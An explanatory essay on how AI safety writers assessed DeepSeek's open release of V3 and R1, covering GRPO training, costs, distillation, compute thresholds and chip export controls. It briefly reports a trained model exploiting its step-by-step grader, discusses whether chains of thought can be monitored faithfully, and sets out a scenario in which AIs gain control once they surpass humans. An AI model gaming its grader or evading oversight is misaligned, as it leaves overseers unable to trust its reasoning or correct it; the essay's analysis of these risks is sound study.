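# How AI safety and rationalist writers judged DeepSeek's openness

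## What DeepSeek published, and what safety writers thought of publication before January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company, released R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem in a long series of written steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, had announced the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but it hid o1's chain of thought and gave no detailed account of the training. DeepSeek published a paper on how it had trained R1 and put the model's weights online. Weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves.

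Such a release is usually called open weights. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model in private or retrain it for another purpose, and its developer cannot take it back. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, but they also remove the gatekeeper who might have stopped a criminal from using it.

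R1 set off a long argument among writers who worry about the dangers of advanced AI. Much of it took place on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in rationality and AI risk, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. A good deal of the rest appeared in newsletters, including Zvi Mowshowitz's, which publishes long commentaries on new models, and *Import AI*, written by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. These writers disagree about openness, but they all write about capability diffusion, the spread of the ability to build or run strong AI to more actors. Clark was still writing about it in July 2026, when he described in *Import AI 465* a shrinking gap between "the controllable frontier and the lawless openly diffused frontier".

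### Publication as a hazard and as a help to research

Some safety writers had long regarded advances in AI as information hazards, meaning true information whose spread can cause harm. In a November 2024 LessWrong thread, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a commenter described an earlier opinion along these lines. It held that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities) is probably easier to build than aligned AGI, which reliably does what people intend. If developers published everything at once, somebody would therefore run an unaligned system before anyone had an aligned one to hold it in check. On this view, releasing weaker models did no great harm, but it probably sped up progress a little and might encourage people to release dangerous ones later.

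By 2024 the same commenter still made the argument about AGI but had dropped the verdict on weaker models. The large companies had stopped publishing, so a lot of good alignment research now used open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. Open weights also gave Congress, the press and academic researchers evidence of what AI could do, and the commenter thought it important that these outsiders "wake up in time". The commenter also thought no company would give away an AGI, and expected Meta, which still talked of doing so, to drop the idea within a year or two. The commenter therefore considered promoting open source "probably somewhat positive" and thought SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, should perhaps have exempted it.

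That revised opinion depends on a forecast that open models will stay too weak to be harmful, and that any company that builds a dangerous model won't release it. The commenter named only Meta as an exception, but the thread was about another company that was promising to release its best work openly.

DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview was an early version of R1 that anyone could try through the company's chatbot. DeepSeek said it would release the weights and a report later. The Decoder noted in *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* that users could watch the model's reasoning as it appeared, while OpenAI showed only a summary. Several people on LessWrong cared more about the visible reasoning than about the model's scores. One called it "really great for the science of studying faithful chain of thought".

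A chain of thought is faithful when its written steps are the reasoning that actually leads to the answer. An unfaithful one may read well while something else inside the network determines the answer. Safety researchers badly want to know how faithful chains of thought are, because people could check a model's intentions by reading faithful ones. With the model's weights, a researcher can alter a step and see whether the answer changes, or examine the network's internal activity while it reasons, whereas a chat window allows much less.

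The first observations were encouraging, though they came from brief experiments by a few people. One commenter found clear English reasoning, with Chinese words in 10 to 20 percent of the chains. Translation showed that the Chinese words stood in for the English words that belonged there. Another commenter worried that a model could learn that human raters approve whatever they cannot read.

People in the thread also disagreed about how surprising the preview was. The original poster had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind. A commenter replied that the usual estimate was six months to a year and that the preview fitted it, since a method is far easier to reproduce once somebody else has shown that it works and hinted at how. This describes a fast follower, a developer that repeats a leader's result soon afterwards and at lower cost. Another person was hopeful that if everyone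 soon gets the weights, there is little reason to spend billions to arrive two weeks earlier.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the figure of $5.6 million

DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which it published in December 2024 along with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 began as a base model, a language model that has finished its main training on text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or to reason.

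V3 has 671 billion parameters, or weights, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or a piece of one). Its design, a mixture of experts, divides much of the network into many small sub-networks, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. Each training step therefore takes about as much computation as it would in a far smaller model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour), or 3.7 days on the whole cluster. The famous price is the total number of GPU hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per hour.

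| Stage of V3's training | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training on instructions and reasoning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek stated in the same paragraph that the sum leaves out earlier research and all trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The sum is a rental price multiplied by hours, so it also excludes salaries and chip purchases. The last row also doesn't show that V3 gained part of its reasoning skill through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The table has no line for the model that produced those outputs, an internal model of the R1 series.

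Mowshowitz, in *DeepSeek v3* (2024), thought $2 an hour "if anything high" and the total fair, given that it is standard practice to count only computation. That seems right if the total is read as roughly what a company would pay to repeat the final run, already knowing exactly what to do. DeepSeek spent more than that on finding out what to do, but the report does not give the amount. The cost of repeating the run matters more for diffusion, because the report also supplied much of the training recipe (the published account of how a model was built): the architecture in equations, the low-precision arithmetic, and the scheduling of work across chips.

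A cheap, strong, open model posed a problem for compute governance, which tries to steer AI by controlling chips and computing power. It also posed a problem for laws whose duties begin at a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation. On 31 December, Mowshowitz asked whether anyone could still hope to contain dangerous capabilities when a developer beyond Western reach was determined to release even its base models. He answered "Not so fast", urged talks with China, and refused to excuse anyone from responsibility for safety.

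### R1 and the method behind it

Three weeks later, DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and released the model itself under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. The paper describes two large models. The simpler one, R1-Zero, is the V3 base model after reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model attempts tasks and rewards strengthen the behaviour that succeeds. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples of reasoning to imitate during this training.

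The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It goes like this:

1. Take a question with a checkable answer and have the current model write a group of answers to it.
2. Score each answer by rule. For mathematics, a program compares the final result with the known one; for code, it runs tests. A smaller rule rewards putting the reasoning between the proper markers.
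3. Compare each score with the rest of the group. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Adjust the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. A cap limits how much the model gains from any one large shift in probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy.

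Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, there is no difference to compare and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups that contain both correct and wrong answers.

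The saving comes from step 3. PPO, the older standard method, trains a second network to predict how well an answer will turn out, and that network is typically as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group's average instead. GRPO spread quickly after R1, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still used the same advantage formula.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 percent to 71.0 percent during training. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to go back over its steps. In a later, expanded version of the paper, DeepSeek counted how often the word "wait" appeared. It was almost absent early in training, occasional between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and frequent after step 8,000. R1-Zero's answers were also hard to read and mixed languages.

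R1 is the repaired version, and DeepSeek built it in four stages, starting again from the V3 base model:

- It trained the model on a few thousand long, readable examples of reasoning.
- It ran reinforcement learning as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This cost a little performance.
- It used the resulting model to write many solutions, kept the correct ones, and retrained the base model on about 600,000 of these plus 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions and other tasks.
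- It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, this time also for helpfulness and harmlessness.

R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, against 79.2 percent for the then-current version of o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent and o1 scored 75.7 percent.

Two details of this procedure bear on the hopes of November. In the last stage, DeepSeek scored the whole response for harmlessness, including the chain of thought, so training rewarded R1 for reasoning that looked harmless. In the expanded paper, the company explained that it had shaped the first examples to sound like a person thinking in the first person, because users like that. It warned that this style might lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects DeepSeek's own engineering. R1-Zero, whose weights DeepSeek also released, is better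 for studying what reinforcement learning alone does to a chain of thought.

It also released six small models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which it made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 samples, a technique called distillation. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0 percent on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6 percent after distillation from R1 instead. Even the smallest distilled model scored 28.9 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model. The release therefore gave developers who could afford large-scale training a method for building reasoning models, and gave others a model they could distill into smaller ones.

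### What the R1 paper disclosed and what it left out

The January paper contains the GRPO formulas, the reward rules, the prompt template, the order of the stages with rough sample counts, and the benchmark results. Section 4.2 covers two approaches that failed. One was the process reward model, which grades each step of the reasoning and not just the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and the model being trained learned to exploit the grader. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many branches and was used in game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough network to guide the search. Reporting failures like these saves competitors months, which is why Mowshowitz thanked the company for the section in *On DeepSeek's r1* (2025),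 though in the same post he was much less happy about the release as a whole.

The paper gave no figures for cost or hardware, as heise online pointed out in *Deepseek-R1*, and included very little about the training data. Mowshowitz also relayed a comment from 1a3orn, who found "approximately nothing" in it about the reinforcement-learning environments, the collections of tasks and automatic checkers that determine the rewards. 1a3orn expected these to matter as much in the next few years as datasets had in the previous three. If so, DeepSeek had published the algorithm but withheld the part that was becoming scarce. Nearly everything it disclosed was capability transparency, meaning information about what a model can do and how its developer made it. It provided hardly any safety transparency, which covers hazard tests, safeguards and known failures.

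DeepSeek filled some of the gaps in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Scientific American reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that training R1 on top of V3 had cost the equivalent of $294,000. That figure is again based on a rate of $2 an hour, for 147,000 GPU hours on H800 chips, and it brings the computing cost of the final runs of both models to about $5.9 million. The expanded paper also breaks down the reinforcement-learning questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 8,000 in bug fixing, 22,000 in science, 15,000 logic puzzles, and a larger general set. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said in Science News's *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the company had "basically showed its hand". That is a fair description of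 what DeepSeek disclosed about the algorithm. For the environments, the paper gives sizes, sources and grading rules, but anyone trying to reproduce them would still have to collect the problems and build the checkers.

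## January 2025: praise for the paper and alarm at the release

Mowshowitz published a long commentary on R1 on 22 January 2025, two days after the release, and wrote several more posts about DeepSeek that month. He liked the model and soon used it for a large share of his AI queries. He often found its chain of thought more useful than its answers. He wanted more companies to report their failed attempts, as DeepSeek had.

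He was less certain about the danger. Partway through the first post, he wrote that it was "not obvious" whether R1 made human extinction more or less likely. By the end, he thought that "going down this road", meaning the continued release of ever stronger models, did make it more likely, but he told readers not to panic about R1 itself.

### What follows from releasing a base model

DeepSeek had not yet said what it cost to turn V3 into R1, so Mowshowitz asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to estimate the cost from the paper, and accepted its answer of $2 million to $3 million in computing. He guessed that doing the same to a leading American model might cost two to four times as much, which many organisations could afford. He concluded that within a year or two, apart from "a few implementation details they held back", anyone with a base model could turn it into a reasoning model quickly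 and cheaply. By his argument, a company that releases only a base model, on the grounds that it doesn't reason well enough to be dangerous, has in effect released the reasoning version too.

The estimate was too high, which helps his case. DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 is between a tenth and a seventh of it.

Mowshowitz held that no known safety training survives once people who want to remove it have the weights, so releasing them makes a version that obeys only its user permanently available. He expected some users to want that version for scams, cyberattacks or terrorism, and at least one to tell it to take over the world for fun.

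A week later Mowshowitz qualified the point about permanence. He was responding to an online argument that if the United States and the European Union banned hosting a large open model, nearly all individuals, companies and laboratories there would stop using it. He agreed that the effect would be large, but said a ban would not stop determined people or a model capable enough to ignore the law. A ban would therefore take the model away from most of its harmless users but not from the people who worried him most.

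Mowshowitz thought open models had not already caused a disaster because they were still too weak, and that this was the only known defence. He considered one other proposal, that well-meaning people with better AI could hold off everyone else. That works only if attack isn't much easier than defence, and if the defenders have a lead, are willing to use it and can keep it indefinitely.

The LessWrong commenter of November 2024 had relied instead on companies having the sense not to give away an AGI. Mowshowitz replied to people who thought this way that giving it away was DeepSeek's stated mission. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said in an interview that the company would not go closed, because a strong technical ecosystem had to come first. The word "first" made Mowshowitz suspect that the policy might change once the ecosystem existed, as OpenAI's had. He checked the translation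 with R1, and R1's answer described the sentence as a lasting commitment.

The last part of the argument is that if much stronger AI were freely available, companies and states would be under pressure to hand it more and more decisions, because those that did would beat those that held back. People could lose control of events without anyone intending it. Mowshowitz argued that when nobody can steer events, power goes to the most capable decision-makers, which would be the AIs once they surpassed humans. By then governments would have no reasonable way left to intervene, and might resort to unreasonable ones.

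Most of the alarm comes from this last step, and R1 is only weak evidence for it. The argument depends on AI far stronger than R1 and on open models staying close to the best closed ones. Mowshowitz himself ranked R1 slightly below o1, and he expected OpenAI to release o3-mini within a few weeks and the stronger o3 within a month or two. R1 is much better evidence for the first step, that adding reasoning to a good base model is cheap.

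### Clark on proliferation

Clark reached a similar conclusion in *Import AI 397*, under the headline "DeepSeek means AI proliferation is guaranteed". He was most struck that DeepSeek had turned ordinary Qwen and Llama models into reasoning models by training them on 800,000 samples of R1's work. Anyone hoping to limit the spread of AI would have to control not only chips and electricity but also the services that strong models run on, because a strong model's written reasoning can train the next one. OpenAI had made such training harder by hiding o1's chains of thought, but now anyone could download R1 and generate as many chains as they liked. In Clark's view, this made controls on those services "moot", and AI capabilities worldwide had taken "a one-way ratchet forward".

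Clark ended the item with "Kudos to DeepSeek for being so bold". Mowshowitz said the release was a step towards disaster. Clark described much the same loss of control but did not say whether DeepSeek should have held back.

### Soft power and the defenders of openness

Dean Ball, an American policy writer who often disagrees with Mowshowitz about regulation, posted a list of points meant to calm people down. He argued that DeepSeek looked so impressive partly because it was among the few very strong teams still publishing detailed research. Ball called this a loss of soft power for America and blamed a culture of secrecy, fed by constant comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. He allowed that secrecy might still be the right long-term strategy despite that loss.

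Mowshowitz agreed that DeepSeek had gained in reputation, but he did not think the gain was worth the information it had given up. He wrote that the company had made "a rather serious mistake" in purely strategic terms, because rivals with far more computing power could now copy its methods and train something better. An anonymous post claimed that engineers at Meta were already frantically dissecting the work. He conceded that the tradeoff is different for a company that wants to give everyone AGI and doesn't care about profit.

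This complaint is separate from the one about danger, and the two can lead to opposite judgments. Someone who mainly wants American companies to stay ahead should be pleased that DeepSeek told them its methods.

Nobody in this exchange measured the soft power. DeepSeek's app reached first place in Apple's American app store that month, but Mowshowitz had simpler explanations: the app was free, had no ads, worked well and showed its reasoning. He was unsure whether the enthusiasm of open-source supporters had made any difference. Ball's point is more convincing when applied to researchers, who could use the paper.

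Mowshowitz also quoted people who welcomed the release. Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator who follows DeepSeek closely, saw no limit to what GRPO could do with a strong base model and wrote, "This is it, the whole recipe. Enjoy." Teortaxes thought DeepSeek could match o3 within a month if it had the chips, and expected the next big advance to come from training two models together, with one setting problems and the other solving them. Zack Davis asked how leaving humans out of the training loop would affect safety. Teortaxes proposed rewarding both models for being "very nice" and expected "mostly smooth sailing" after that, but admitted it might be harder, and Mowshowitz was sure it would be.

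Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, compared DeepSeek to the Google of about 2004, which had described its methods so that others could copy them. He argued that everyone would have called it a great week for AI if a laboratory in the American Midwest had published the same work. A LessWrong commenter favoured open models for privacy, because an organisation can run one on rented servers without trusting an AI company with its data.

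Mowshowitz thought open weights did little for ordinary users. He argued that most people need a good free app, which DeepSeek could have offered without releasing the weights. In his view, the weights mainly add uses that a developer would refuse to serve. His argument leaves out alignment researchers, who need the weights for their experiments, and organisations worried about privacy.

On 31 January Mowshowitz complained that he had heard no argument for how humanity would keep any collective control if everybody had an AGI on their desk. The defenders of openness he quoted mostly talked about progress, competition and privacy, and none of them gave such an argument. Because he chose the quotations, better answers may have existed elsewhere.

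### How much the paper added

Before R1, outsiders could only guess how o1 worked. Sasha Rush, a computer scientist, recalled that he and others had considered four possibilities. The easiest was "guess and check", in which a model tries many answers and learns from the correct ones. The R1 paper showed that this was enough, and reported in its section on failures that DeepSeek could not get two of the harder ideas to work.

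DeepSeek's list of failed approaches saves rivals time, including careless ones, so Mowshowitz's praise for that section needs some defending. One defense is that the list is good science and adds little danger because, unlike the weights, it gives nobody a working model. This seems right, but Mowshowitz didn't spell it out. He also called it "a shame" that R1 brought advanced AI closer, and by that standard the list does some harm too, though the harm may be small. Lifan Yuan, another researcher, argued that the problems DeepSeek met with process reward models could be solved, so a reader who took the section as final might even have given up too early.

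The paper matters less if others would soon have found the method anyway. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the paper showed DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Ball had bet that a Chinese company would reproduce o1's approach within three months, and R1-Lite-Preview appeared after about ten weeks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought reproducing o1 was not the hard part once base models were good enough and o1 had shown the way.

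The researcher Dibya Ghosh had spent six months on a similar training setup two years earlier and could not make it work, because the models weren't ready. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, another researcher, had been training language models on checkable rewards since 2019 and thought the base models had improved while the reinforcement learning had stayed the same. GRPO had been public since early 2024.

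The paper's main contribution was probably to confirm that a simple and largely known method works on a strong base model, which spared other teams months of trying harder methods. Mowshowitz accepted that somebody would have built an open reasoning model eventually, but not that anyone should have expected one this good this soon. If the strong base model was harder to obtain than the method, DeepSeek gave away more by releasing the weights of V3 and R1 than by publishing the paper, and Mowshowitz was right to direct most of his alarm at the weights.

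### Sky-T1, and what R1 changed

On 31 January Mowshowitz gave an example of how cheap the last step had become. He wrote that two weeks after R1, a group at Berkeley had used DeepSeek's techniques to train a reasoning model called Sky-T1, starting from QwQ-32B-Preview, for $450.

The price is correct, but the rest is not. NovaSky's own announcement, *Sky-T1*, gives 9 January 2025 as its citation date, and Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley Announces Sky-T1-32B Open Source AI Model* (2025) covered the model on 15 January, five days before R1 came out. NovaSky started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model without special training in reasoning. It used QwQ, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to generate solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and science. It then discarded the wrong solutions, used GPT-4o-mini to tidy the format, and trained the Qwen model to imitate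 the remaining 17,000, without any reinforcement learning.

Training Sky-T1 took 19 hours on eight H100 chips, or 152 GPU hours, at roughly $3 an hour. As with V3's $5.6 million, that cost covers only the final run, not generating the samples or anything Alibaba had spent on the two models. Sky-T1 scored 43.3 percent on AIME 2024, up from 16.7 percent for the model it started from and slightly above the 40.0 percent of o1-preview, OpenAI's early version of o1. On GPQA Diamond it scored 56.8 percent, far below o1-preview's 75.2.

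Sky-T1 therefore isn't evidence that DeepSeek's paper spread, but it supports the broader claim that turning a good model into a reasoning model is cheap. It also makes Clark's ratchet look less sudden, because people could already copy from an open model with visible reasoning.

R1 was a much better teacher, though. In *Bespoke-Stratos*, Bespoke Labs describes training the same Qwen model on about as many examples as NovaSky had used, but with solutions written by R1 and a modified version of NovaSky's data process. The resulting model scored 63.3 percent on AIME, 20 points more than Sky-T1. Some of the gain may come from the modifications, which let the company keep a larger share of the correct solutions, but the change of teacher is the obvious explanation. Bespoke Labs also noted that its model almost matched DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size with 47 times fewer examples, which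 suggests that far fewer than Clark's 800,000 samples were needed.

Later projects closed the remaining gap. In *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) surveyed the attempts to reproduce R1 and noted that DeepSeek had released neither its training data nor the full settings. One of the projects they describe, Light-R1, began with a million mathematics problems, kept about 76,000 that a small model usually got wrong, and had R1 solve them. After a second round of training on some 3,000 of the hardest, its 32-billion-parameter model scored 73.0 percent on AIME. DeepSeek's distilled model had scored 72.6, which is effectively the same on a test of 30 questions. This kind of distillation spreads an existing ability to other models, and neither of these surpassed R1 itself, which scored 79.8.

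### Reproducing the reinforcement learning

R1's public weights made its answers easy to copy, but repeating its training was harder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls R1's pipeline "technically transparent" and treats it as the standard reference for this kind of training, but teams that tried to follow the paper in early 2025 had difficulty.

The clearest account comes from a group at the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, the base model that DeepSeek had brought to 47 percent on AIME 2024 with reinforcement learning alone. The ByteDance group got 30. It then added a series of changes, one on top of another:

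| Training method | AIME 2024 score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight, in long and short answers alike | 42 |
| Replace groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong | 50 |
| DeepSeek's own run, for comparison | 47 |

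The second change fills in a small missing detail. GRPO caps how much more likely a token can become in one update, usually at 20 percent. The cap has no effect on a token with a probability of 0.9, since 20 percent more would be 1.08 and probabilities stop at 1, but it keeps a token with a probability of 0.01 from rising above 0.012. Unusual ideas therefore spread slowly while familiar ones take over, until the model writes nearly the same answer every time and GRPO has nothing left to compare. Yu and colleagues raised the upper cap to 28 percent and left the lower one unchanged.

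They suspected that DeepSeek had left important details out of its paper. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show which ones. The two teams trained on different questions, and DeepSeek may have solved the same problems in other ways. The gains in the table also depend on the order in which the group made the changes. The 17-point gap measures how far a capable team fell short when it started with the published algorithm. Teortaxes was wrong to call that algorithm the whole recipe, and Mowshowitz had been right to make an exception for details DeepSeek held back.

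The exception ended on 17 March, eight weeks after R1's release, when the ByteDance group published its results, code and 17,000 training questions. The group had passed DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps.

The fixes then went into the standard tools. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, traced which new methods had reached seven widely used open-source packages for this kind of training. Only 37 of 1,598 papers proposing a general method had their method added to even one. The higher cap from *DAPO* appeared in the first package a day after publication and is now in all seven, and the group's other fixes are each in five or six. Pan counted what the packages offer, not how many people use it, but someone repeating R1's training in late 2026 could change a few settings to turn on most of what the ByteDance group had needed to work out.

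## January to summer 2025: chip controls, compute thresholds and the race with China

V3's low price persuaded many people that computing power no longer mattered much, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release. People who hoped to govern AI through chips faced the same doubt about computing power, because DeepSeek had come close to the best American models with chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules.

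Mowshowitz argued that week that DeepSeek had not made compute thresholds pointless. DeepSeek had learned to get more out of each chip, but a company that used the same methods with more chips would get a better model. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, described this as a curve relating computing power to performance. A better algorithm bends the curve, and more computing power moves a developer further along it.

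This is a good answer to the claim that scale has stopped mattering, but it doesn't address the worry that many more developers will soon be able to build what only a rich company can build today. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) had already named both effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that every developer gets more from the same budget, so the largest investor can go further. In their model, the largest investor reaches a new capability first and has moved well ahead by the time a developer with a moderate budget gets there.

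Mowshowitz's argument relied on the performance effect, while people who said compute governance could no longer work had noticed the access effect. A law that uses a compute threshold has to account for both effects.

### What a compute threshold can catch

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Its developer then has extra duties to test it and report serious incidents. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on the day DeepSeek released R1, but SB 53, a California law from September 2025, uses the same threshold.

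A common rule of thumb for the computation in a training run is 6 × parameters × tokens. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again. In a mixture of experts, only the parameters active for each token count. For V3 this gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

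a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The number fits DeepSeek's other figures. Over 2.664 million GPU hours, it comes to about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of an H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is ordinary for a large run. At the same speed, the 147,000 GPU hours that turned V3 into R1 would add less than 0.2 × 10²⁴. Neither threshold would have caught R1.

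Efficiency gains make the problem worse each year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that they were about fourfold a year, up from his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that better algorithms and architectures bring a threefold gain a year. The table applies each rate to a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

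| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed two years later | Years until a run of V3's size is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68-fold | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 |
| 4-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |

At Amodei's rate, a model that would exceed the American threshold if trained today would fall below the European one if trained in two years. The rate in the last row is probably too high, because Amodei's guess includes better hardware, which makes each operation cheaper but doesn't reduce the number of operations. The threefold rate excludes hardware improvements and still brings the requirement almost down to 10²⁵.

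Over the same two years, the leading companies also buy more chips. Epoch estimated that computing resources were growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a company that starts with a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would use about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP two years later. If its methods also improved threefold a year, matching the new model with the original methods would take about 190 times the original compute.

A compute threshold therefore has to rise over time if it is meant to mark the frontier, and fall if it is meant to mark a fixed level of danger. Thresholds can still help a government find the few companies likely to reach a new capability first, have their models tested, and use the delay before others catch up. They can't contain the capability after that, and they miss final training steps that use little compute. Training Sky-T1, the $450 reasoning model from Berkeley, took at most about 5 × 10²⁰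 FLOP even if its chips ran at full speed throughout, which is a twenty-thousandth of the European threshold.

### Whether the chip controls had failed

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, with limits on processing power and on the speed of the links between chips. According to CSIS, officials had assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed under one of the limits, but Nvidia simply slowed the links on its existing designs. It blew tiny fuses on finished A100 chips, and it made small changes to the newer H100 to create the H800. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the mistake by December 2022, but it didn't ban the two modified chips until October 2023.

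Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang argued from these dates in the newsletter ChinaTalk that it was too early to say the controls had failed. DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips it could buy legally before the rules tightened, and these worked about as well as H100s for DeepSeek's purposes. Chinese companies were still running data centres with tens of thousands of chips from that period, while American companies were building data centres with hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang expected the controls to hurt when the Chinese data centres needed replacing.

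They also thought that controls affect a whole industry more than they affect any single training run. AI companies use 60 to 80 percent of their computing power to serve users, and they use the same chips to generate training data for later models. So a country short of chips can still produce an impressive model now and then, but will have trouble running it for hundreds of millions of people. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said Chinese companies needed about twice the computing power for the same result because their methods were weaker, and had to double that again because they used data less efficiently. He said the embargo on high-end chips was the company's problem, and money never had been.

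Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (29 January 2025) made the opposite case. It begins with two familiar weaknesses of the controls, that smugglers sell banned chips and that Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad. Its main argument is that scarcity fosters innovation, so the controls may be speeding up China's progress. On this view, engineers who could not get enough of the best chips had to find efficient methods, and China will have both those methods and good chips once it makes its own.

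This argument has some merit. The H800's weakness was its slow links between chips, and CSIS notes that many of DeepSeek's improvements suit that limitation. But Heim and Huang pointed out that finding efficient methods takes many experiments, and DeepSeek had run Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100 chips. Amodei also denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. Even if scarcity helped, DeepSeek published the results, so American companies could use them too, with far more chips. Brookings would need to show that China gained more from the shortage than it lost, and DeepSeek's success alone doesn't show that.

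Heim and Huang expected strong AI capabilities to reach China eventually despite the controls. They wrote that controls "buy valuable time", which governments should use to build defences against harmful uses.

### Amodei's essay and the fear of a missile gap

Amodei's essay first argues that DeepSeek's V3 was roughly what anyone should have expected. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its mid-2024 model, nine to twelve months before he wrote, for a few tens of millions of dollars. If efficiency improved fourfold a year, an equally capable model should by then have cost about a quarter as much. Amodei allowed another factor of two because V3 was somewhat weaker, so a cost of about an eighth of Sonnet's would have been normal. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with "a few tens of millions", though he gave no exact figure for Sonnet and nobody outside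 Anthropic could check the comparison. He concluded that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, for a good deal less money.

R1 impressed him less because companies had only just begun to spend on reinforcement learning for reasoning. A small budget still bought large gains, so several companies could do well at it. He expected this to end quickly as spending rose to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

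Amodei thought export controls mattered because he predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China got the chips too, he argued, there would be two AI powers, and China might put more of its talent and industry into military uses. If it didn't, the United States and its allies would lead alone, at least temporarily, and might make that lead last because AI can help build better AI. He thought smuggling could supply tens of thousands of chips but not millions, because a billion dollars of trade is much easier to hide than a hundred billion.

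Mowshowitz supported the controls and agreed with most of the technical analysis, but he read the essay as a call for America to race towards self-improving AI and so win a decisive advantage. He found this "rather alarming and deeply disappointing" from a company founded on safety. He also doubted that the race was between two nations, since the contestants were several companies that might not act together or obey their governments.

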